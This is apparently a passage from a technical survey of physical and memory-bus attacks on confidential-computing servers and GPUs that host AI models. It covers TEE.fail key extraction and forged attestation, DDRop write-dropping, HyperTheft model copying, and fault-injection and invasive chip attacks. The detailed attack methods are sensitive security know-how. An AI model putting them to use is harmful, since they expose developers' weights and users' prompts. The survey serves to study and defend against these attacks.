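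The tree took up memory and slowed programs down. Lee and colleagues give 93.5 MB as the largest protected area then available to programs, out of 128 MB that the processor set aside. Cloud customers wanted to run whole applications in enclaves, on servers with several processors. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper that Intel first published in 2021, explain that each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by 8. Server processors now support up to 1 TB of encrypted memory, which is 8,192 times as much as 128 MB. Since

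8⁴ = 4,096 and 8⁵ = 32,768,

the tree would have needed five more levels. The processor might have to fetch data from every level to check a single block.

Intel left the tree out of its server processors, so encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access. But without stored version numbers, the ciphertext depends on nothing except the key, the data and the address. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, describe the calculation as

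m = T(a)

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

where a is the address, v is the data and c is the ciphertext. T turns the address into a mask m, P is the encryption step, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The same data looks different at two addresses because the masks differ. At a single address the mask stays the same, so equal data always gives equal ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

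The table shows three writes to one address, with invented ciphertexts.

| Data written | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a counter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3FA9 | 3FA9 |
| 2 | C108 | 5E77 |
| 7 | 3FA9 | 901D |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can tell that the first and third values are the same. The encrypted PCIe link to a confidential GPU uses message counters to avoid this weakness.

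Intel knew about the limitation. Johnson and colleagues list no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks on the server version. They add that its encryption protects data only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not from one who observes it while the system is changing the data. An interposer can watch the ciphertext for as long as the machine runs.

### Reading a secret four bits at a time

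An attacker who sees two equal ciphertexts learns only that the data was equal. To learn what the data was, the attacker needs a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to values. Building one is infeasible for a random 16-byte value, which has 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but easy if a program chooses the value from a short list.

Suppose a program divides a 256-bit secret into 64 pieces of 4 bits. For each piece, it looks up one of 16 values in a table and copies it to a fixed address. The attacker already knows what each of the 16 values looks like when encrypted at that address. Each look-up then reveals

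log₂ 16 = 4 bits,

and all 64 look-ups reveal

64 × 4 = 256 bits.

Even without the dictionary, the attacker could label the 16 ciphertexts A to P and write down the order in which they appear. Only the match between labels and values would be missing, and there are at most

16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³

ways to assign them. A well-equipped attacker could try them all, whereas trying all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible secrets is out of the question.

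Software that produces digital signatures often uses look-ups like these. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, it multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number k. To save time, it first calculates a table of small multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, fetching the matching entry for each group of bits. TEE.fail made a dictionary of the encrypted entries, watched which ones the software used, and recovered k from a single signature.

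They had to manage it with one signature, because the software picks a new random k each time. But one k is enough to reveal the permanent private key, d. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r × d) / k

and h is a number calculated from the signed message. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a public prime number. Anyone who knows k can rearrange the equation to get

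d = (s × k − h) / r.

Programmers usually write cryptographic software in "constant-time" form, so that its running time and the addresses it uses do not depend on secret data. This should defeat an attacker who sees only addresses, as in Membuster, but repeated values still produce repeated ciphertext. TEE.fail also extracted signing keys from the constant-time code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. AMD's newest processors prevent the host's software from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but a probe on the memory bus can still read it.

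### What a forged report proves

Intel's attestation uses a chain of signatures. Each server has a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. An Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave uses the PCK to certify a second key, the attestation key. Another enclave uses the attestation key to sign reports, called quotes. The customer checks the signatures from the quote back to Intel.

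TDX relies on the same certification enclave as SGX, so an attack on that enclave undermines both. The researchers extracted the PCK from a server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They then used it to certify their own attestation key, which let them sign quotes with any contents on any computer.

A genuine quote is evidence that particular software is running in an isolated environment on a genuine Intel processor. An attacker who has obtained a key that Intel certified can forge a quote, filling in the software and security status that the customer expects. The customer can't tell it from a genuine one because its signatures are valid. If the customer's system releases a model's decryption key whenever a quote passes verification, it will release the key to the attacker.

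Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not solve the whole problem, because attackers can also steal keys from an application's enclave. In an attack on the blockchain system Secret, the researchers ignored the attestation keys and read a private key directly from the application's enclave, which gave them the master key for the whole network. An AI service that signs messages or exchanges keys inside a confidential virtual machine might leak its own keys in the same way, depending on how its software handles them.

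### Borrowing a report from another GPU

According to Asad and Grunseid, a customer who wants to use a confidential GPU on a Blackwell system has to check a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate NVIDIA report for the GPU. An attacker cannot use Intel's key to forge the GPU report. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and that only a security processor on the GPU can use it.

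In TEE.fail, the attackers took a genuine GPU report from another computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need to forge one. The other computer had an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, but that GPU was not doing the customer's work.

To make sure that the report is not an old one, a customer can include in the request a random number that the GPU must sign. This doesn't prevent borrowing. The signed number doesn't prove where the GPU is, so an attacker can forward the number to the other GPU and return its answer.

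The host's quote normally makes up for this by showing the customer which software is running in the virtual machine. The customer trusts that software to request a report from the GPU attached to it. The two checks can otherwise be separate. Intel's attestation service, for example, collects independent evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU, verifies the TDX quote itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If an attacker forges the quote, the customer has no assurance that the GPU report came from the right machine.

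The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TDX. They attacked two applications, a tool for hosting Jupyter programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. A user of the language model would have seen a successful check and then typed prompts that the machine's operator could read. A developer who uploaded private weights after the same check would have exposed them to the operator too.

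The researchers did not read the GPU's own memory or break the PCIe link's encryption or NVIDIA's signatures. The H100's memory holds plaintext, but Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe it would be difficult and likely to destroy the chip. They also warn that compromising the confidential virtual machine is enough to undermine the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU does and fully controls the GPU's configuration.

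### Tying the GPU report to its host

NVIDIA does not appear to have bound its GPU reports to the host machine since the attack. The closest public work is a draft standard by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA for confidential GPUs on Azure. The May 2026 version, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), describes a combined attestation result for the processor, virtual machine and GPUs. The customer is supposed to release secrets only if a verifier has established that all of them are trustworthy and belong together.

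The result has an optional field stating whether the parts are "provably bound to each other", with the values true, false and unknown. The field gives verifiers a standard way to report the answer, but it doesn't give the GPU a way to prove which host it is attached to. The July version of *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) still lists preventing substitution as a goal, so the work was unfinished nine months after TEE.fail.

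Some operators link the CPU and GPU reports themselves. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that puts NVIDIA's report inside the TDX quote, in a field reserved for user data. The quote's signature then covers the GPU report, so swapping the report afterwards invalidates the signature. But an attacker with an extracted PCK can sign a new quote containing any GPU report, including a borrowed one.

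If a GPU's report identified its host, an attacker would find it harder to use the report with a different host, but the customer's data might still be exposed. An attacker who owned a confidential GPU could connect it to an unprotected host and forge that host's quote. The host would receive the customer's data in readable form before encrypting it for the GPU. The customer would therefore need both a reliable link between the two devices and a host key that the attacker could not extract.

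### What the attacker needs

Extracting the key requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, which gives 16 DDR5 channels, and the researchers could observe only one. They therefore modified the operating system to store the data they wanted in memory on that channel. They also had to force this data out of the processor's cache and control the enclave's progress to record at the right moment.

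The attack in this form requires both physical access to the server and administrator rights, so a technician who could only open the server could not carry it out. The server's operator has both, as does anyone who buys a suitable server. The need for administrator rights is a smaller limitation than it may seem, because TEEs are meant to withstand a hostile operating system.

The physical access can also be brief, because an attacker who has the PCK can forge quotes without returning to the server. The attacker could even extract the key from their own machine and use it to impersonate a protected service elsewhere, for as long as customers accept that key. Guarding one data centre does not prevent this unless customers can also tell whether a quote came from there.

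The risk is greatest in networks that admit any machine with a valid quote, which is common in the blockchain systems the researchers attacked. A customer of a large cloud provider is better protected if the provider keeps attackers away from its servers and the customer can confirm that the quote came from one of those servers. Intel and AMD exclude these physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are designed to stop.

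*TEE.fail* affects many current servers, including those with Intel's 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which Intel named in its announcement about the attack. The researchers expect the weakness to last because Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Their interposer only recorded traffic, while active interposers can also change it.

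### Recovering a working model from ciphertext patterns

An attacker who cannot trick a customer into handing over a model might be able to steal one that is running in encrypted memory. A year before TEE.fail, Yuan and colleagues tried this in HyperTheft on models that ran on the processor inside a TEE, without a GPU.

The weights show few repetitions because the software loads them before the model runs and does not keep rewriting them. However, the software writes many intermediate results to the same addresses, and functions such as ReLU set a lot of these results to zero. When two zeros in a row go to one address, the ciphertext stays the same. The weights affect which results become zero, so the pattern of repetitions contains indirect information about the weights. Hua and colleagues used the same zeros in their attack on accelerators that skip them.

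Yuan and colleagues recorded a 1 whenever two consecutive writes to an address had the same ciphertext, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that generates weights for another network, to generate weights from this record for a new model that would do the same job as the original. They did not try to work out each of the original weights because the record covers only part of the calculation.

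The attacker trains the hypernetwork on their own models and data. For one set of photographs, the researchers took eight categories, such as types of animal or vehicle, and paired them in every possible way:

8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs.

For each pair of categories, the researchers trained a small model to tell the two apart and recorded its ciphertext pattern. The hypernetwork learned to turn such a pattern into working weights. The researchers then tested it on models that distinguished two categories absent from its training data. Training took about 7.5 hours on one graphics card.

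To copy a model that chooses between ten categories, the attacker needed at least ten recordings, one for an input from each category. Each recording was used to produce a small model that recognised one category. The attacker could also generate several versions of that small model from the same recording and combine their predictions by voting. The table gives results for copies of ResNet image classifiers when the attacker knew only the type of input and the task.

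| Task | Accuracy of originals | Accuracy of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 categories | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Chest X-rays, 2 categories | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Small photographs, 2 categories | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ImageNet photographs, 10 categories | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ImageNet photographs, 10 categories, 21 versions voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

Random guessing would be right half the time with two categories and a tenth of the time with ten, so the copies clearly captured something of the originals. The paper's headline range of 77–97% leaves out the weakest result, 68–73%, although voting or using a deeper copy improved that result considerably.

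HyperTheft's copies have different weights from the originals and often a simpler structure, so they are less close to the originals than Hermes's copies, which contained the original weights. Yuan and colleagues argue that exact recovery would be impractical because a few wrong weights can ruin a network, but the studies they cite for this changed carefully chosen weights rather than random ones.

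An imperfect copy can still help with other attacks. An attacker with suitable images could send them to the original model and use its answers to train the copy further. Copies trained this way matched the originals' accuracy using about 15% as many queries as there were images in the original training set, while training from scratch took at least 80%. The researchers also used the copies to guess whether a particular image had been in the training data. They were right 57–66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 67–81% with full access to the original.

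An attacker who also knew the original's structure could use a copy to find which weights to damage in a bit-flip attack. Between 93% and 99% of the weights that appeared critical in the copies were also critical in the originals. The researchers did not flip any bits inside a TEE.

They did not use an interposer either. They read the ciphertext for large image transformers with software on AMD's SEV, which allowed this at the time. They simulated the recordings for the smaller models because the tool they wanted did not work with the latest firmware. They say a probe on the memory bus would also work, but it might capture less. If the software writes several results to one address in quick succession, the cache may hold them and send only the last one to memory.

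An interposer on one of 16 channels would also miss most of the writes that do reach memory. HyperTheft might still work, since it did well in a test that removed 63 of every 64 writes. But the test removed them at regular intervals, while an interposer on one channel would miss whole ranges of addresses.

The models were small by current standards, and a language model with billions of weights would be much harder to attack. For the transformers, the researchers recovered only the attention layers and assumed that the rest of the model was public. The attack also does not directly apply to a confidential H100, which keeps its intermediate results in its own memory, where an interposer on the host cannot reach them.

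For models that run in a server's encrypted memory, Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results before writing them. Equal results would then differ slightly and produce different ciphertexts. Neural networks tolerate small random changes, so they should lose little accuracy, but the researchers did not test this defence. Cryptographic software could not use it so freely, because a signature with even one wrong bit is invalid.

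## Dropping and replaying memory writes

An active interposer, unlike those in WireTap and TEE.fail, interferes with traffic on the memory bus so that the processor later reads something other than what it last wrote. Battering RAM, the 2025 attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, did this on the older DDR4 memory by redirecting memory accesses. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did it on DDR5, the memory in current servers, with an interposer that makes the memory discard selected writes. The attacker doesn't need to learn the encryption key.

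### Redirecting addresses on DDR4

A server that runs confidential virtual machines has to stop its own operating software from accessing their memory. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), encryption keeps the contents confidential and the table protects their integrity. But the processor applies the table's rules to the address the software requested, while the memory module acts on whatever address arrives over the bus.

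In a toy memory with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, the host's software is not allowed to access positions 4 to 7. Position 6 is 110 in binary. If an interposer forces the first digit to 0, the module receives 010, which is position 2. When a protected program writes to position 6, the module then stores the ciphertext at position 2, where the host's software can copy it and later put the old copy back. Researchers call this aliasing because two addresses lead to the same place.

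The same team had already used aliasing in 2024, in an attack called BadRAM that needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The Battering RAM interposer, which KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros, got around these fixes by behaving normally at first, so a check for aliases that runs only at start-up would not detect it. It began redirecting addresses later, "with just a flip of a switch", according to a statement from the researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

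In an October 2025 statement, Intel acknowledged that the method gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX and can be used against attestation keys. The server version of SGX encrypts all enclaves with one key, so data encrypted for one enclave decrypts correctly for another that later uses the same address. An attacker could therefore save a victim's ciphertext and read it through their own enclave.

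### Old data that still decrypts

Both attacks work because freshness is not guaranteed. Suppose an address holds version 7 of some value, and a program writes version 8. The processor encrypts version 8 and sends it out, but the memory never stores it, so the ciphertext of version 7 remains. When the program next reads the address, the processor decrypts that ciphertext and returns version 7.

The decryption gives no sign of trouble. Reversing the encryption formula that Yuan and colleagues gave for server memory produces

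v = P⁻¹(c ⊕ m) ⊕ m

where c is the ciphertext, m is the mask calculated from the address, P⁻¹ is the encryption step in reverse and v is the data. The old ciphertext was made with the right key for the right address, so v comes out as valid data. Nothing in the formula depends on when the processor wrote it. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

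An integrity check may not detect a dropped write, because the old block and its matching check value both remain in memory. The original SGX's tree of version numbers would have detected the old block. Johnson and colleagues considered protecting more memory by storing more of those numbers on the chip, but the protected memory would have grown only in proportion to the on-chip storage.

*SecScale* (2024) says server SGX has integrity checks that stop other kinds of tampering, but Intel claims no integrity protection against physical attackers. An optional setting may explain part of the difference. Some newer processors have a mode called cryptographic integrity, which adds a keyed check value to each block of memory. The default mode, logical integrity, is aimed at tampering by software.

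Intel had also heard about replay specifically, nearly a year before DDRop was disclosed. In its October 2025 statement, Intel thanked two people at the security company Fortanix for reporting a potential attack that would need an interposer capable of replaying memory.

An attacker who drops a write can only leave whatever was already at the address, whereas a full replay can restore any old value they have recorded. The attacker therefore has to get something useful into that address beforehand. They also have to pick the right write to drop, because dropping writes at random would mostly crash the machine.

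### Why DDR5 needed a different method

On DDR4, most address bits have their own wires, so an interposer can change one bit and leave the rest of the command intact. DDR5 uses fewer wires for commands and addresses and sends many commands in two parts, so a wire that carries part of the address at one moment carries something else the next. Forcing that wire to a fixed value would probably corrupt the command rather than redirect it to another address. De Meulemeester and colleagues call the DDR4 technique impractical on DDR5.

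A damaged command turned out to be useful in itself because the memory module discards it. The module checks incoming commands for transmission errors using parity, an extra bit that makes the total number of ones even. For example, the bits 1011 contain three ones, so the parity bit is 1 and the total is four. If interference flips any one of these bits, the total becomes odd and the check fails. The module then discards the command, since a garbled write could overwrite the wrong data, and raises an alert so the processor can deal with the error.

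DDRop deliberately causes a parity error, so the memory module discards the write, as designed. It also suppresses the alert that would report the error. Because the processor gets no confirmation of ordinary writes, it continues as if the data had been stored. Engineers designed the parity check for accidental errors, which are unlikely to block the alert as well.

DDRop's interposer runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers, including the one in TEE.fail, needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, which the server's users or administrators could notice. DDRop's task is simpler in one respect, because it only has to interrupt the traffic at the right moment, not record it.

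| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under €50 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Drops writes | $159 |

The $159 figure is the cost of parts for one complete system when someone builds ten, so getting that price means spending about $1,590. The figure excludes assembly and the research needed to design the board. Excluding the research matters less than it would for most attacks, because the researchers have published their designs and code.

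### Taking over page tables on Intel TDX

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read data from it.

The attack targeted the page tables, as GPUBreach did. Here, the tables determine which memory a virtual machine can reach, so TDX keeps the host's software away from them. Trusted Intel firmware manages the tables, and the processor encrypts them with the virtual machine's own key.

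The host still has to supply the memory for the tables. When it hands over a new page, the firmware first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps its earlier contents, which the attacker has prepared to decrypt into page-table entries of their choosing. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe this step as completely deterministic. The attacker's own virtual machine on the same server can then access any physical address, including other customers' memory.

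An attacker who can access a victim's memory address still can't read the data there, because each virtual machine has its own encryption key. Anything the attacker's machine writes to that address looks like random noise when decrypted with the victim's key. In the default integrity mode, the processor accepts this noise, and the researchers found a location where writing noise was enough for their attack.

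Every virtual machine under TDX has a control structure that contains a debug flag. In normal use the flag is off, and the host cannot inspect the machine's memory. Overwriting that part of the structure with noise has a 50% chance of turning the flag on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within five attempts is

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%.

With the flag on, the host can read the victim's memory in plaintext through the ordinary debugging interface. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, which is itself a replay, and the processor accepts it. The victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged.

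Cryptographic integrity mode blocks this attack because the check value depends on the key, so data written under the attacker's key fails the victim's check. Intel had recommended the mode against Battering RAM for a similar reason, and offers it on 5th generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. But the mode does not distinguish new data from old data written under the same key, so the attacker can still tamper with their own virtual machine.

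An attacker who controls a virtual machine should still be unable to change its launch measurement, a fingerprint of the software the machine started with. The firmware records this fingerprint at launch and includes it in every attestation report. However, the attacker's machine can write readable data into its own control structure because both use the same key. The researchers started their own virtual machine, replaced its fingerprint with that of a legitimate workload, and requested a report. The firmware issued a valid report containing the false fingerprint. The attack works in both integrity modes.

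An operator who turns on cryptographic integrity therefore protects customers whose virtual machines are genuine, but not customers who have connected to the attacker's machine by mistake. Attestation is supposed to prevent that mistake.

In TEE.fail the attacker steals a signing key, but here the false report comes from a real TDX server with the interposer installed, so the attacker depends on that machine. Intel has no stolen key to revoke, although it could presumably stop vouching for the server if someone discovered the fraud.

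### Stale memory on AMD servers

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP by leaving old contents in their memory. They claim forged attestation only for TDX. AMD's ownership table does not stop the interference, because the lost write is legitimate and disappears after leaving the processor. The attack needs no software bug in the victim, because it uses the functions with which the host normally moves protected memory.

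An earlier attack suggests how serious stale data can be on these machines. *CacheWarp*, a 2024 paper, showed that the host's software could interrupt a virtual machine at a chosen moment and discard changes still in the processor's cache. Memory then held the old values, much as it does after DDRop drops a write. The attack did not rely on any particular feature of the victim's software, and it worked on a version of SEV that AMD had presented as preventing all attacks on integrity.

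### What an AI service would expose

The DDRop demonstrations on TDX attacked virtual machines, not a working AI service, so the consequences for AI are a fairly direct inference from how confidential GPUs work. The host's confidential virtual machine handles prompts, weights and keys before the GPU does, and keeps them in the DDR5 memory that DDRop targets.

In the default integrity mode, an attacker who switched on debugging would get whatever was in the virtual machine's memory at that moment. Prompts and answers pass through a busy server constantly, so almost any copy of its memory should contain some. The weights are harder to capture if the server loads them once and then deletes its own copy. The attacker would have to read the memory during loading or hope that some of the weights remained afterward.

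Encryption keys may be the most valuable data an attacker could find. If the developer delivers the model as an encrypted file, the virtual machine needs a key to open it. An attacker with the file and that key, which might be only 32 bytes long, would have all 16 GB of an 8-billion-weight model. The virtual machine also holds the keys for its encrypted PCIe link to the GPU. An attacker who obtained those while recording the link could probably decrypt the traffic, making it as readable as the traffic that Zhu and colleagues exploited in Hermes.

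A forged launch measurement would let the attacker skip the search, because developers and users who trusted it would send their keys and prompts straight to the false virtual machine.

TEE.fail borrowed a GPU report, but this attacker might not need to. The false virtual machine runs on a real TDX server, which could have a real confidential GPU attached, so both reports would come from the same computer. The proposals to bind the GPU's report to its host would not expose this fraud, because the GPU really would be attached to that host and only the claim about which software was running would be false.

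Connecting the GPU directly to a confidential virtual machine would not help much either, because the prompts and weights would still spend time in the host's DRAM, where DDRop attacks them. Intel's technology for such connections is TDX Connect, which the *2026 Intel Platform Security Report* presents as part of "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads.

Stale data could also do harm without anyone reading it. A service might keep using an old list of permitted users after its operator had removed someone, or old model weights after the developer had replaced them. The second case would be most realistic for models that run on the host processor, since their weights stay in the server's memory. The board is built for DDR5 server memory, so it could not be used on a GPU's HBM or GDDR7.

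### One visit and control of the host

The attacker must visit the server once to install the board, which takes minutes. They also need control of the server's operating system or hypervisor (the software that manages its virtual machines) and of its BIOS (the firmware that starts the server). After the visit, they can carry out the whole attack in software.

One person can therefore install the board and another can use it later from somewhere else. Someone who tampered with memory modules during shipping would still have to gain control of the server or work with its operator. As with TEE.fail, the operator already has both physical access and control of the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues do not think ordinary laptops and phones are at risk, because the attack targets servers with TDX, server SGX or SEV-SNP.

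The board has to stay in place for as long as the attacker wants to drop writes, whereas TEE.fail's attackers could remove their equipment once they had the key. DDRop's small size and normal speed make it hard to notice from the server's behaviour, but someone who opens the case might see it.

An attacker who controls the host's software may not always need a board. In Mior, XCA obtained a similar effect on SEV-SNP with software alone. AMD's security processor must set up the ownership table before any protected virtual machine starts. The researchers changed the routing inside the server so that the security processor's reads and writes went to a device under their control instead of the DRAM. Its start-up checks passed, but the real memory never received the protections. The host could then read and change virtual machines' memory or forge valid attestation reports. A manufacturer may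 be able to correct the routing mistake behind this attack in firmware, whereas DDRop works because the memory encryption itself has no freshness check.

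## Where non-invasive attacks end

The bus and memory attacks described so far leave the chips closed. At the other extreme, an attacker can cut a chip open and put needles on its internal wires. Researchers disagree about how to classify some of the methods in between. Isakov and colleagues count feeding a chip the wrong voltage or clock frequency as invasive, and they list cold boot as both probing and invasive. Lee and colleagues use the phrase "fully invasive" for methods such as probing a chip's internal wires or removing and photographing its layers. They separately discuss faults caused through the power supply, the clock or electromagnetic pulses.

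The distinction affects the choice of defence. Encrypting off-chip memory protects the weights from someone who reads the bus, but not from someone who can read the decrypted values inside the chip.

### Three tests for the boundary

An attack might count as invasive if it involves opening the package, leaves a lasting change, or needs a specialised laboratory. Recording a memory bus meets none of these criteria and putting needles on a chip's internal wires usually meets all three, but other cases are less clear.

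| Case | Package opened? | Lasting change? | Laboratory needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold boot on a Raspberry Pi | No | No | No |
| Recording the links between Hopper GPUs | No | No | Perhaps |
| Electromagnetic pulses on a Neural Compute Stick 2 | No | None reported | No |
| Voltage faults on NVIDIA's GA100 die | Apparently not | Yes | Apparently not |
| Reading a chip with a laser through its back | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

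Cold boot falls in the same category as probing by every test, because the chilled memory chips stay closed and still work afterwards. The similar attack on a processor's on-chip memory is harder to classify, because the data was inside the chip but the package could stay closed. Lee and colleagues say that attack exploited the on-chip memory's separate power supply.

Whether an attack needs a laboratory is a poor test of whether it is non-invasive, because equipment gets cheaper. In one of the H100's confidential modes, the NVLink connections between GPUs carry plaintext. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise this data, but added that a suitable analyser might be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. A DDR5 analyser might also have seemed hard to obtain before TEE.fail described a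 recorder built for under $1,000.

Lasting damage is not a reliable sign of an invasive attack either. The voltage attack on the GA100 permanently changed the chip but did not require opening it, while a laser can read an exposed chip and leave it working. Whether the attacker opened the package is the most useful of the three tests, because the package is the barrier the defender relies on. Even so, Isakov and colleagues note that recovering weights from a chip's power consumption may require opening some chips but not others, so the same method can count as invasive for one chip and non-invasive for another.

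### Measuring a chip from outside

The currents inside a working chip change with the data it processes and produce an electromagnetic field that a nearby sensor can pick up. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used this field to reconstruct images being processed by a Google Coral Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator for small devices.

The attacker first learns how the signal relates to the data, a stage called profiling. An image-generating neural network then helps turn the measurements into a picture. The researchers reconstructed images from several network architectures running on the chip. They point out that edge devices often handle faces, fingerprints and medical images.

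An attacker who recorded an unencrypted camera link would get the exact picture. A reconstruction is less certain because a generative network can add plausible details that were not in the original. However, encrypting the device's memory would not stop the reconstruction attack, since the chip must decrypt the data before computing on it.

The method would probably be harder to use on a large GPU. Lee and colleagues explain that an accelerator's arithmetic units work in parallel on different inputs and weights, so an attacker measures a mixture of their signals. A data-centre GPU has far more of these units than an Edge TPU, and it often serves several users at once.

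### Disturbing a closed chip

The electromagnetic pulse attack that caused wrong answers on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 also left the chip's package intact. In *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2025), Bhasin, Jap and colleagues removed only the stick's plastic case. They used a low-cost pulse generator and targeted a small classifier of handwritten digits.

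Finding pulses that worked took about 10 million attempts, and most of the faults during the search were crashes or failures to load the model. When the researchers repeated the successful pulses, 21% of the repeats caused a wrong answer, 32% caused a system error and 47% did nothing useful. The 21% success rate therefore applies only to an attacker who has already done the search.

In one type of fault, numbers in a late layer became very large. One changed from −1.5 to 2,046, and the network gave a single wrong digit a probability of 100%. Flipping one bit of −1.5 in the stick's 16-bit number format gives either an invalid number or a value no larger in magnitude than 1.75, so the pulse must have changed several bits or disrupted a step of the calculation.

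Another type of fault changed many intermediate results by about 1 on average, which was also enough to produce a wrong answer. Smaller errors in about 300 first-layer values had no effect because the later layers absorbed them.

The attackers could not choose the wrong answer. They also had little control over timing, because the stick's internal workings are secret and its run time varied slightly. Oyama and colleagues had much more control when they added marks to pictures travelling over a camera's wires, but their attack needed a model with a backdoor.

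Disturbing the power supply can have longer-lasting results. In November 2026, a researcher who publishes as Kate reported a voltage attack on the CMP 170HX, a card that NVIDIA made for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*. The card contains the same die as NVIDIA's A100, the GA100, but NVIDIA disabled some of its features with fuses, which are permanent one-time switches on the die.

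The attack lets someone who has the card blow fuses of their choosing. Kate turned a card sold with 8 GB of usable memory into the equivalent of an 80 GB A100. The extra memory was already in the package, and earlier software methods had unlocked 64 GB of it. The modified card also performed 85.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 72.5 trillion for an ordinary A100:

85.9 / 72.5 ≈ 1.18, or 18% faster.

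It was faster because it had 124 working processing blocks, while NVIDIA enables only 108 on the A100.

Kate did not steal a model or any data, but the result matters for security because NVIDIA also uses fuses for security features. Kate argues that blowing a fuse should only add restrictions, since nobody can economically reverse it, but blowing some fuses on this die removes restrictions. If newer dies had a similar flaw, an owner might be able to weaken protections that customers assume are permanent. The A100 has no confidential mode, and nobody appears to have shown this on a GPU that has one. Another researcher found the same vulnerability independently, and Kate informed NVIDIA before publishing.

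### Opening the package

An attacker who removes the chip's packaging, a step called decapsulation, can attack the die in several ways. One is microprobing, which uses very fine needles placed on the chip's internal wires to read or change signals. Isakov and colleagues expect this could bypass the encryption of a model or its users' data, because the chip handles both in plaintext.

In DeepLaser, an attack that Isakov and colleagues describe, researchers opened a chip and used a laser to flip bits in the function that produces a network's final outputs. Flipping a high-order bit in one output makes its category outweigh the others, so the attacker can directly influence the answer. However, Bhasin and colleagues note that the target was a simple 8-bit microcontroller running very small networks. The same attack would be much harder on a GPU because it spreads each layer over thousands of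 arithmetic units.

An attacker can go further by imaging the chip, removing its layers one at a time and photographing each, which can reveal the complete design. Commercial laboratories routinely open chips. The electronics analysis company TechInsights (2025) took apart NVIDIA's B200, found eight HBM stacks beside two large pieces of silicon, and identified the memory's supplier.

A laboratory can learn a chip's design from a sample it has destroyed, but not the model's weights, because DRAM loses its contents without power. Some other secrets remain stored, such as those in antifuses, a type of one-time memory. IOActive's *New Academic Paper* (2025) announced a method for reading them inside an opened chip. Rahman, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor (2021), in *An End-to-End Bitstream Tamper Attack Against Flip-Chip FPGAs*, used failure-analysis equipment to read encryption keys from FPGAs, which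 are chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. With the keys, they could tamper with the encrypted configuration.

An attacker may therefore do better by targeting a key than the weights. If a manufacturer put the same key in every device, an attacker who destroyed one device to extract the key could expose the models on all of them. NVIDIA avoids this by giving each GPU a different identity key. Extracting one would still let an attacker sign false reports in that GPU's name until NVIDIA revoked the key. No published attack seems to have done this.

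Each failed invasive attack on a data-centre GPU could cost tens of thousands of dollars in hardware alone. The table compares invasive attacks with probing.

| | Probing attacks | Invasive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Exposed wires, connectors and memory modules | The die, or the wires inside its package |
| Cost | From under $10 to about $1,000 of equipment in several published attacks | A specialised laboratory, and often several devices |
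| Traces left | Usually none after the attacker removes the equipment | An opened package and often a dead chip |
| Data reached | Whatever leaves the chip, such as weights, inputs and addresses | Also keys, fuses, decrypted data and the chip's design |
| Defence | Encryption of links and memory, with integrity and freshness checks | Sensors and shields on the chip, and enclosures that react to tampering |

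### A shield for the back of the chip

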